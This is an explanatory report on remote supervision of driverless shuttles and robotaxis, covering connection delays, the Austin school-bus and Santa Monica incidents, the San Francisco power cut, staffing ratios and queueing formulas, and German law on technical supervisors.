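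The table also shows a weakness in the vehicle's own check. In three of the four planned situations, the shuttle asks because its sensors cannot detect approaching traffic. If the assistant overlooks a car and tells the shuttle to go, the shuttle cannot detect the mistake. Wolf and colleagues classed vehicles that needed this kind of clearance from a safety driver as Level 2. An operator that wants to rely on the vehicle to refuse bad advice should check, for each planned request, whether the vehicle can verify the answer.

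### How much delay matters

Markey asked the companies for their average and worst-case delays. His office published the one-way figures below. A dash means the office gave no figure.

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, centres in the US | 150 ms (median) | – |
| Waymo, centres in the Philippines | 250 ms (median) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
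| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

These delays are serious for remote driving. At 10 mph, a vehicle moves 2.2 m during a half-second delay, so the remote driver sees it 2.2 m behind its real position. It then moves further before the steering or braking command arrives. At the ISO limit of 6 km/h, the vehicle moves only 0.8 m during the same delay. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but found no study or federal standard that sets a threshold for remote assistance.

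While a shuttle waits behind a van for its images to reach the supervisor, other road users keep moving. If the images take half a second to arrive, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers 2.8 m in that time. If the supervisor then spends ten seconds studying the scene, the cyclist covers another 56 m. As with emergency braking, the person accounts for most of the delay. The shuttle therefore needs to check the scene again just before it moves. Zoox similarly says that its vehicles would not act on guidance based on stale information if that guidance conflicts with the current situation.

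This works only if the shuttle can detect the cyclist. At a junction where it cannot detect traffic from the sides, the supervisor's video is the only protection, so delay matters again. If the video is 0.3 seconds behind, a car approaching at 50 km/h is about 4 m closer than it looks. The ISO standard sets requirements for this "distance error due to latency". Operators could also install roadside sensors at such junctions to send data straight to the shuttle.

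### When the connection fails or nobody answers

Aurora's rule for its lorries is a good one for shuttles too. If a specialist does not answer a request, for whatever reason, the lorry should still be safe because it would carry out a manoeuvre such as leaving the motorway. A shuttle stopped behind a parked van meets this rule fairly easily, but it is at greater risk if it loses its connection halfway round the van, in the oncoming lane.

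If the connection fails during remote assistance, the ADS is still driving and can finish the manoeuvre, but if a remote driver is steering, nobody can finish it. Under the ISO standard, the vehicle continuously checks the connection during remote driving, and moves to a minimal risk condition or stops immediately if the connection is not good enough, which could leave it in the wrong lane. This is another reason to prefer remote assistance, and to approve a path only when the shuttle can complete it alone.

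A late answer can also be dangerous. Suppose the supervisor approves the path, the connection drops for 20 seconds, and the approval arrives when a lorry is coming the other way. May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired. This requires the vehicle and the control centre to agree on the time, and ISO requires their clocks to match to within 0.05 seconds.

The companies differ on what a vehicle should do when it loses contact. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and that if a whole centre fails, another takes over its requests. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one, partly so that staff don't lose track of the fleet. Nuro's vehicles automatically enter a safe state.

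Markey's office considers this an admission that the vehicles depend on timely human help. The objection is partly right, because a vehicle that always pulls over when it loses contact needs people to complete its trip. It needs them for safety only if it can't reach a safe place by itself, and the office points out that the companies assume it can.

Many vehicles may also need help at once. In December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars because a major power failure in San Francisco had put out the traffic lights, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). A shuttle operator has only a few junctions to plan for, so it can prepare for this more easily than a robotaxi company. It could, for example, tell every shuttle to wait at its next stop when the signals fail.

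### The wrong answer in Austin

A vehicle can stop correctly, send a sensible question and still do the wrong thing because a person gives the wrong answer. This happened to a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The account below comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

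A westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The road had two through lanes in each direction and no divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road.

An empty Waymo car travelling east towards the bus was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed, this time in the lane next to the Waymo car. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. The car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

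Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers. The ADS drove the sixth, the only one that had stopped and asked before passing. It should have stayed stopped. As with the Toyota shuttle in Tokyo, a person restarted a vehicle that had stopped by itself for good reason.

#### Why didn't the car reject the answer?

All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice, but his office says the Austin case casts doubt on this. Two weeks before the NTSB published its account, Waymo said in its letter that the automated driving system can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths.

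The NTSB has not yet explained why the car accepted the answer. A likely reason is that the agent supplied a fact rather than a suggested path, and the ADS had requested that fact because it could not determine it. The road ahead may also have been clear, in which case a collision check would have found nothing wrong. Collision checks are valuable, but they don't stop a vehicle from breaking a rule that exists because a child might run out a second later.

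Markey's office raises two explanations that seem unlikely: that the agent had no US driving licence, and that a slow connection had delivered outdated pictures. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and the stop arms were out before the question and after the answer, so even an old picture should have shown them.

The question itself may have contributed. It combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were active, so "No" could be an answer to either. Flashing lights may also look dark in a single frame. This is speculation, because the NTSB has not reported what the agent saw. Still, a shuttle operator could easily avoid both problems by asking one thing at a time and showing several seconds of video.

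It could also treat the two possible answers differently, because a wrong "No" from the supervisor could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" makes the shuttle wait behind a bus for another minute. The shuttle should therefore need stronger evidence to go than to stay, such as agreement from a second person or a clear view of the bus with its stop arms folded in.

Waymo says that TÜV SÜD, a German certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. Waymo also withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining, but retraining one agent would do little good if the wording of the question caused the mistake.

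#### What the companies say

In a brief published response to the NTSB's account, Waymo said it appreciated the agency's work, according to World Auto Forum's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*. In January, before the agent's mistake became public, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the school bus incidents involved a collision. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* also quotes him as confident that Waymo's record around school buses was better than that of human drivers.

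Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, disagrees. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he estimates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations may be ten times that of human drivers. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and no one has properly tested either claim.

Motional told Markey that remote assistance had never caused or contributed to a crash or near miss involving its vehicles. Asked the same question, May Mobility said its agents can't override the vehicle and referred him to its crash reports. That answer is only partly reassuring, because the agent in Austin didn't override the vehicle either.

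The NTSB has described a wrong answer from an agent only in the incident of 12 January, but the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 to correct their software. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA began to examine in November 2026 whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

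A limit could have prevented the question. In November 2025 the school district asked Waymo not to operate while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Koopman suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars, or used online bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. A robotaxi company would lose a good deal of business by stopping every school morning. But a shuttle on a fixed loop might pass one school bus stop, and its operator could hold it at the station for ten minutes.

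### The collision in Santa Monica

Eleven days later, another empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road between that car and the one in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked, struck her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

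Remote assistance had no part in the braking. An agent in Novi then called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

This is a sensible division of work. The car had to brake on its own because a person in Michigan could not have stopped it in time, but it needed a person to explain to an emergency operator what had happened. Waymo says the car had slowed to less than 6 mph when it hit the girl, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, as Education Week (2026) reports. The second figure comes from Waymo's own model. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have behaved differently near a school at drop-off time, which is a question about the limits Waymo had set.

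Moving a vehicle after a collision takes more care than approving a path round a van. The supervisor has to know where the injured person is, including whether anyone is under the vehicle or against its side, where the cameras may not reach. The review panel in Columbus preferred to leave a shuttle where it was until a supervisor or the police gave permission to move it. That rule is safer when the supervisor can't see all round the vehicle, even if the shuttle blocks the road.

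### Looking after passengers from a distance

The remote supervisor also has work unrelated to driving. The ISO standard requires remote monitoring to include the status of passengers, and its list of data includes sound and video from inside the vehicle. But the standard describes support for driving and does not cover the wider roles in running a service (ISO, 2023), so the operator has to write its own procedures for events such as a passenger fainting.

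Companies divide this work in different ways. Tesla's remote staff can talk to passengers who ask for help, and can lock and unlock the doors. At Waymo, some agents check whether a car is occupied or dirty, while a more experienced team in the United States deals with collisions, talks to passengers and the police, and arranges towing. Motional's agents have no access to the cabin cameras or microphones, which protects passengers' privacy. But an agent who approves a departure then can't check whether a passenger is still standing, so someone or something else has to.

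A passenger who falls and loses consciousness can't press a call button, so the system should automatically show the supervisor the cabin after every emergency stop. The supervisor should ask whether anyone is hurt before the shuttle moves again. If someone is seriously ill, it may be best to continue to the next stop, where an ambulance can reach the door, rather than halt at once in a narrow lane.

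A passenger who is being harassed may be afraid to speak to the control centre in front of the person threatening them, so a silent alarm is useful. The supervisor can watch, speak to everyone in the cabin and call the police. Choosing where to open the doors is harder, because the victim has a chance to leave and find help at a busy stop but may be in more danger on an empty street at night.

**Wheelchair boarding.** A supervisor can extend a powered ramp, watch the passenger board and hold the shuttle until they are ready, but can't strap the wheelchair in. The shuttle needs a securing system that passengers can use by themselves, or the operator needs staff at the stops. Without either, removing the attendant will exclude some of the people who most need the service.

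Passengers must be able to open the doors by hand, without power or permission, because if the cabin fills with smoke they can't wait for someone to answer a call, and a fire might cut the connection. The shuttle can play recorded evacuation instructions, and a supervisor who is still connected can add details about the situation, such as which side has traffic.

Police and fire crews first need to know that the shuttle won't move. A supervisor can switch off the ADS and confirm this through the shuttle's loudspeaker, or by telephone if the crew can find the number. Crews may also want the shuttle moved out of the way. Motional says its agents may direct a vehicle to move or stop at an emergency scene, while the ADS remains responsible for doing so safely.

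These calls take far longer than a question about a parked van. A supervisor who talks to an injured passenger until the ambulance arrives might be busy for 15 minutes, and somebody else has to answer the other shuttles during that time.

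## How many shuttles can one person supervise?

One person can supervise many more shuttles by answering requests than by watching continuously. If ten shuttles each request help twice an hour, about five requests would arrive during the 15 minutes a supervisor might spend with an injured passenger. Those requests could probably wait, because each shuttle stops before it sends one. If the supervisor had to watch all ten shuttles drive, the other nine would go unwatched during that time.

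### A formula from robotics

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, related it to how long a robot can work alone and how long a person spends dealing with it. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Mulitple UAVs* (2014) discusses a common version for unmanned vehicles:

FO = NT / IT + 1

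Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below a set level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level. While one robot works alone, the person has time to deal with NT / IT others, which makes NT / IT + 1 robots including the first.

Suppose a campus shuttle asks for help every 30 minutes and each request takes 1.5 minutes. It runs alone for the other 28.5 minutes, so the fan-out is 28.5 / 1.5 + 1 = 20. If someone had to watch the shuttle continuously, the neglect time would be zero and the fan-out would be one.

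An operator could raise the number of shuttles each person supervises to about 40 by halving either the number of requests or the time each one takes. Halving the number of requests is safer, because staff who hurry may give more wrong answers like the one in Austin.

The formula relies on optimistic assumptions. Crandall and Cummings (2007), who worked on the same problem, assumed that the robots were all of one kind and performed independent tasks. Shuttles on a single loop are not independent, since one that stops in its lane blocks the one behind. The formula also assumes that two robots never need attention at the same time. A supervisor with 20 shuttles would be busy for every minute of the shift, so 20 is an upper limit and too many for a staffing plan.

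### Watching several vehicles at once

Remote driving takes up nearly all of a person's attention. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, a 2023 study of remotely driven lorries, found that a fleet could complete all its trips with almost no delay if it had 0.6 remote drivers per lorry. Each driver could therefore cover about 1.7 lorries, presumably because lorries spend part of the day parked.

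Watching is less demanding until one vehicle needs help. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) cites a question from Hashimoto and colleagues about how many extra operators the other vehicles need when one vehicle needs a takeover. Under continuous monitoring, the cautious answer is enough operators to watch every vehicle that the first operator has stopped watching.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from a Coventry University study, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Adam Bogg and Stewart Birrell asked 24 people to monitor three, five, seven and nine simulated vehicles in separate 15-minute trials. Participants watched video from every vehicle on one large screen. Each video had a coloured border, a text message from the vehicle and a timer showing how long the vehicle had been stationary. Participants had to notice stuck vehicles and pass them to another operator, so they never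 had to help one themselves.

Participants did best with five to seven vehicles. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles that needed no help. The researchers' abstract says people could manage nine for a short time without a significant drop in performance, but the university's press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), says performance "dropped considerably". The abstract is probably more reliable, but either way, 15-minute trials are weak evidence about a full shift.

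These figures come from a task closer to watching a fleet display than to standing ready to stop a shuttle at any moment. Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, according to Coventry University, and a shuttle at 20 km/h travels 72 m in that time. The figures therefore don't show how many shuttles one person could supervise if they had to be ready to stop any of them immediately.

#### The mistakes people made

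Bogg and Birrell (2026) found in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* that the longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help, whether it needed help or not. Of the needless calls, 53.7 per cent were for vehicles picking up or dropping off passengers, and another 22.4 per cent were for vehicles at traffic lights.

This matters for shuttles because they pick people up at every stop. One participant said a deliberate stop began to look like a malfunction as time passed without news from the vehicle. A message such as "passenger boarding" might prevent many of these calls.

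Participants mostly followed the vehicle's own assessment, helping 92 per cent of the time when it signalled for help and leaving it alone 94 per cent of the time when it didn't. The researchers also tested an amber border that normally appeared after the vehicle had stood still for ten seconds. People intervened more without the border, although the researchers had expected them to miss more problems. The border reduced needless interventions, but it also reduced interventions in situations designed to prompt them. A supervisor who trusts a reassuring display may leave a shuttle alone when its self-assessment is wrong.

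The number of drones one person can supervise depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* concluded that one experienced operator could supervise the health of up to 15 aircraft with the right automation and displays. But checking that an aircraft works is only part of the job, so the researchers had to study separately how many aircraft one person could direct on a mission.

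Giving a supervisor more shuttles is not always harmful. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* warns that too much information can overload staff, and that very few requests in a shift could make them less vigilant. A service with three reliable shuttles might do better to give its supervisor other useful work than to require constant screen-watching.

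### A queue of requests

If supervisors only answer requests, the limit depends on how long the shuttles can wait. The figures below are illustrative.

Ten shuttles each ask for help twice an hour, and a request takes 1.5 minutes on average. Twenty requests an hour create 30 minutes of work, so one supervisor is busy half the time and has a load of 0.5. If requests arrive at random, and most are short but a few are long, the standard formula for the mean wait with one supervisor is:

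W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

S is the average time per request and ρ is the load. Half the requests arrive while the supervisor is busy and have to wait. The mean wait over all requests, including those the supervisor answers at once, is 1.5 minutes. With two supervisors, one request in ten has to wait, and the mean wait falls to 6 seconds.

| Shuttles | Load on one supervisor | Mean wait, one supervisor | Mean wait, two supervisors |
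|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 30 seconds | 1 second |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 minutes | 6 seconds |
| 15 | 0.75 | 4.5 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 1.0 | No stable average | 30 seconds |

At 20 shuttles, which is also the fan-out, a single supervisor can never catch up. The formula slightly overstates the waits for a small fleet because it assumes that shuttles waiting for an answer can still send new requests. Even so, a service that needs answers within about a minute could not assign ten of these shuttles to one person.

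The table also shows that a shared queue shortens the mean wait, from 1.5 minutes when two supervisors each look after their own ten shuttles to 30 seconds when they share all 20. German law currently requires the technical supervisor to be a natural person. In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper, the German digital industry association Bitkom asks for an organization to be allowed to fill the role, with clearly assigned jobs for its staff, and argues that this would make larger fleets easier to run. The queueing figures support working as a team, but the law would still have to make clear who is responsible for a mistake.

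One person may not be enough even when waits are short. Wolf and colleagues cite Dix and colleagues' argument that nobody can support one vehicle and oversee a whole fleet at the same time, because each task requires a different picture of the situation. Wolf and colleagues therefore split the work between a remote operator and a fleet manager, but accept that one person might do both in a small fleet. In the ten-shuttle example, that person would spend half the time handling requests, and nobody would be watching the fleet display during that time. A service with one supervisor should therefore rely on alarms to report a stuck shuttle.

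The interaction time is also hard to predict from laboratory tests. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) tested only three scenarios and treats the workload it measured as a lower limit. An operator could start with one supervisor for a few shuttles, record how often the shuttles request help and how long each request takes, and add shuttles only when those records justify it.

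### Ratios in use

Tallinn Airport in Estonia has shuttles with no safety operator on board, but in October 2026 each still had its own remote supervisor, AviationPros reports. At this ratio, removing the onboard operator does not reduce the number of people needed to supervise each shuttle. Auve Tech, which makes the shuttles, is developing systems that would let one person oversee several.

Robotaxis have reached much higher ratios. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. These agents answer requests and do not watch the vehicles continuously.

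Not all 3,000 vehicles are on the road at once, however. Waymo says they drive over four million miles a week, or about 190 miles a day each. Assuming an average speed of 15 mph, each vehicle drives for about 13 hours a day. Roughly half the fleet would be moving at a typical moment, or about 23 vehicles per agent. The 70 agents also include the team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, so fewer are free to answer ordinary requests.

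Theoretical ratios can be far higher. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes Goodall's estimate that 19,072 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States. The estimate assumes one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving. At that rate, an operator who was never idle could support nearly 4,800 moving vehicles (397 hours divided by five minutes).

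Waymo's real ratio is about 200 times lower, probably partly because the 397 hours are based on how often its automated driving disengaged in California in 2018, and vehicles can also ask for help without disengaging. A sensible operator also keeps staff in reserve. *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) similarly used disengagement reports from the robotaxi company Cruise to estimate how many people a New York taxi fleet would need. It found significant potential for savings over one person per vehicle, but it focused on how requests can arrive in groups, which simpler estimates leave out.

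### When every vehicle asks at once

If all ten campus shuttles ask for help at once and one supervisor answers them in turn at 1.5 minutes each, the last shuttle waits 13.5 minutes and the mean wait is 6.75 minutes. If this happened every half hour, the load would still be 0.5, the same as when requests arrive at random, but the mean wait would be four and a half times as long. With two supervisors, the last shuttle would still wait 6 minutes. Five supervisors would be needed to keep every wait to 1.5 minutes or less.

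#### The San Francisco power cut

The clearest real example involves robotaxis. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the state regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a vehicle also requests confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer, so some vehicles stood waiting at junctions with unlit signals. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

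Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, said the company's vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledged that a "concentrated spike" in requests had created a backlog and added to congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed vehicles. They had worked in smaller power cuts, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

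Vehicles made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during those 11 hours, according to the filing, and some stopped more than once. Waymo points out that not all the stops happened at dark signals, and that over 96 per cent ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. But a vehicle may block a junction for a long time before it drives on. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

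The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. According to The Voice of San Francisco, city staff called Waymo's emergency-services hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. A fleet operator should therefore have separate staff for emergency calls, so that a surge in requests from vehicles doesn't delay those calls.

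Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That seems mostly right. The cars waited as designed, but Waymo let them keep driving into an area where they needed more help than the company could give. Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

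A delay in suspending service can lead to long waits because the queue of requests grows quickly. If requests arrive twice as fast as staff can answer them, for example, the wait grows by one minute every minute. Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after its surge, and at that rate a new request would by then face a 55-minute wait. Waymo has not published its actual waits.

Waiting vehicles can also cause more requests. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a certain order. That is difficult if the system treats every vehicle as independent. On a campus loop with one lane in each direction, the supervisor might need to release the shuttle at the front first, even if another shuttle's request came earlier.

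#### More staff or fewer questions?

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would have helped during the outage, but a company would need to keep many of them trained and would rarely use them.

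Waymo has mainly tried to reduce the number of requests its vehicles send to remote staff. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark an area as having a power cut. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said vehicles there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

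This should shorten the queue far more than a few extra agents would. It also removes a human check when junctions are most confusing, so it is only safe if the vehicles can cross dark junctions reliably on their own. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that they can, though agents may have confirmed some of them. A shuttle operator without such evidence would do better to hold its vehicles at their stops, which also frees the supervisor to deal with passengers.

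#### Floods and network faults

Answering faster helps less in a flood. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November 2026 after several robotaxis got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo said it had followed the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Reducing the fleet left fewer vehicles that could get stuck, but an earlier pause would probably have prevented more of the trouble. Rain is easier to forecast than a substation fire, so a shuttle operator could set the rainfall at which every vehicle returns to the depot.

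A network fault alone could cause a surge of requests. Under the example limits for the campus loop, a shuttle stops if it loses its connection for more than 20 seconds. A 25-second fault at the control centre would therefore stop all ten shuttles. If each needed a person to release it, ten requests would arrive as soon as the connection returned. The operator could avoid most of them by letting a shuttle restart itself when the road is clear and its self-tests pass, so that a person handles only the rest.

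Some vehicles will still need someone to fetch them in person. After the power cut in San Francisco, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles at least 63 times. If one technician needs half an hour to move each stranded shuttle, the tenth waits four and a half hours for the technician, and adding more supervisors doesn't shorten that wait.

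## What does the law demand of the supervisor?

In Germany, a driverless shuttle may carry passengers without anyone watching it continuously, but a qualified person must be ready at all times to answer its requests and switch off the automated driving. Other countries have their own rules on whether a person must watch, what that person may do to the vehicle, how many vehicles they may supervise, and who is liable for a mistake.

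### Germany requires readiness, not constant watching

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act have regulated driverless vehicles since 2021. The current text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), includes amendments from May 2026. To run a shuttle in regular service, an operator needs a vehicle that meets the technical requirements, a permit for that vehicle, an approved operating area and an ordinary registration. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants the vehicle permit, though a European type approval also counts. On most roads, an authority of the federal state approves the operating area.

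Under section 1e, the vehicle must handle the driving task in its operating area without a driver's intervention and without permanent monitoring by the remote supervisor, whom German law calls the technical supervisor. A shuttle that is safe only while somebody watches it doesn't qualify, even if the operator has enough staff to watch it constantly.

According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the German parliament, the supervisor is not meant to monitor the vehicle constantly but must be ready at any time to deactivate it or release a manoeuvre when the vehicle sends a request. In its 2024 presentation *German Framework for Autonomous Driving*, the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport adds that the supervisor is "not a substitute for the driver".

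The law requires a supervisor mainly because of a treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which was written on the assumption that every vehicle would have a driver. According to the Deutscher Bundestag memorandum, a United Nations road safety forum agreed in 2018 that driverless vehicles are acceptable if a person can deactivate them, either from inside the vehicle or from any distance away. The supervisor's off switch therefore has a legal purpose as well as a practical one.

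### What the German supervisor may do

Suppose a delivery van blocks the campus shuttle's lane in a German town, beside a solid white line. Continuing would break a traffic rule, so the shuttle must first enter a minimal risk condition. It then proposes a way past the van and sends the supervisor enough data to judge it. If the supervisor releases the manoeuvre, the shuttle carries it out by itself.

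The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum includes almost the same example, along with two others. A supervisor might let a vehicle pass a traffic light that is stuck on red, or let it drive slowly to the next lay-by so that passengers can get out. If a disturbance arises suddenly and needs an immediate response, the vehicle has to deal with it alone, anywhere in its operating area.

The supervisor may also specify a manoeuvre that the vehicle has not proposed. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and, if it would endanger anyone, refuse it and stay in or return to a minimal risk condition. When the supervisor or a passenger switches off the automated driving, the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop instead of simply losing power.

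The Road Traffic Act gives the supervisor four duties:

- assess a proposed manoeuvre and release it, if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic safety;
- deactivate the automated driving immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary;
- evaluate the vehicle's signals about its own condition and take any measures needed to protect traffic;
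- contact the passengers immediately when the vehicle goes into a minimal risk condition.

Parliament rewrote the supervisor's first duty while considering the bill. The amendment, also published by the Deutscher Bundestag, expressly requires the supervisor to assess the manoeuvre. If the video is too dark or too old to show whether the road is clear, the supervisor must leave the shuttle where it is.

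These rules would not necessarily prevent a mistake like the one in Austin, where a remote agent told a robotaxi that a school bus was not loading pupils. In Germany, the vehicle must reject manoeuvres that endanger people, but it can't reject every manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule, because one purpose of a release is to allow such manoeuvres. If it detected nobody near the bus, it might accept the agent's wrong answer.

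The second duty has a similar gap. The supervisor must deactivate the vehicle when it signals the need, but an ADS that has misclassified a child as a shadow sends no signal. German law addresses this by requiring the vehicle to recognize its own limits and the manufacturer to declare formally that it does. This is consistent with supervision by limits, but it makes the evidence behind the declaration very important.

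#### Restarting after a stop

Detailed rules are in an ordinance, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2022), which parliament amended through the same Act of May 2026. The ordinance lets a vehicle without conventional driving controls leave a minimal risk condition only when the supervisor prompts it. Before prompting it, the supervisor must investigate what triggered the stop and whether it was necessary, and record the result.

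If a defect caused the stop, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, staff must remove it from the road immediately and can use the stored data to investigate afterwards.

In Germany, shuttles without a steering wheel could not restart themselves after a brief network fault, which limits one way of shortening the queue of requests. If a fault at the control centre stopped ten of them, the supervisor would have to release them one by one and immediately contact the passengers in all ten. One person could reach them that quickly only with an announcement to the whole fleet.

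It is better to prevent the stops. The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum interprets the requirement for adequate radio connections as requiring redundancy, so that if one connection fails, another remains. A shuttle with a second mobile network could keep driving during a fault in the first. A second network would not help if the control centre lost power, so the operator would need a backup for that too.

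#### Driving by hand

Under these rules, the supervisor cannot steer the shuttle from the control centre. The ordinance permits a hand-held remote control only within 6 m of the vehicle and at walking pace. A technician could use one to move a shuttle out of a junction, much as the conductors at Mcity did, but would have to travel there first. Anyone driving the shuttle faster by hand must sit inside it in a proper driver's seat.

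The ordinance is therefore stricter than the ISO standard for low-speed shuttles, which permits up to 60 seconds of remote driving. German operators lose a quick way to clear a blocked lane, but they also don't depend on a person steering with delayed video.

### How many shuttles, and who may supervise them

German law allows one supervisor to be responsible for several vehicles. The Deutscher Bundestag memorandum adds the condition that the supervisor can still fulfil the duties in each individual case. Neither the Act nor the ordinance sets a maximum number of vehicles or a response time in seconds. On timing, they require only that the vehicle send its request with "sufficient" time in reserve.

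The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs the shuttle service, has to justify how many shuttles it assigns to each supervisor. When it applies for an operating area, it must prove that a supervisor can deactivate each vehicle and release manoeuvres at all times. The authority must withdraw its approval if this is no longer assured. A keeper that wants one supervisor for ten shuttles would do well to submit records of how often the shuttles request help and how long they wait for it. It should also explain what happens when all ten request help at once, because a good average would not show that the supervisor can fulfil the duties "in each individual case".

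#### Qualifications

The supervisor must have a degree or state technician certification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The ordinance also requires training by the vehicle's manufacturer, a driving licence for that class of vehicle and proof of reliability. The supervisor may have no more than three penalty points on their driving record.

This seems expensive, given that the supervisor mainly answers questions about parked vans. Staffing one desk for 16 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 112 hours of work a week, or about three full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness.

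The supervisor may use helpers with the keeper's consent. Helpers need three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade, but no engineering qualification. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, ending with a practical test that includes simulated breakdowns. Helpers with the right driving licence may release manoeuvres themselves. An operator can therefore already run a team with a shared queue, although the ordinance does not specify whether the supervisor has to be on duty while the helpers work.

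The yearly test is a sensible requirement. A supervisor of reliable shuttles may go months without an emergency, so simulated emergencies may be the only practice available.

#### Checks before the shuttle leaves the depot

Much of the human work that German law requires happens while the shuttle is not carrying passengers. Every day before service, staff must take it for a test drive and then check its brakes, steering, lights, tyres, chassis, sensors and safety systems. They must fully inspect it every 90 days, and it needs an official roadworthiness inspection every six months. The people responsible for this work need a master craftsman's certificate in vehicle mechanics or an engineering qualification with three years' experience.

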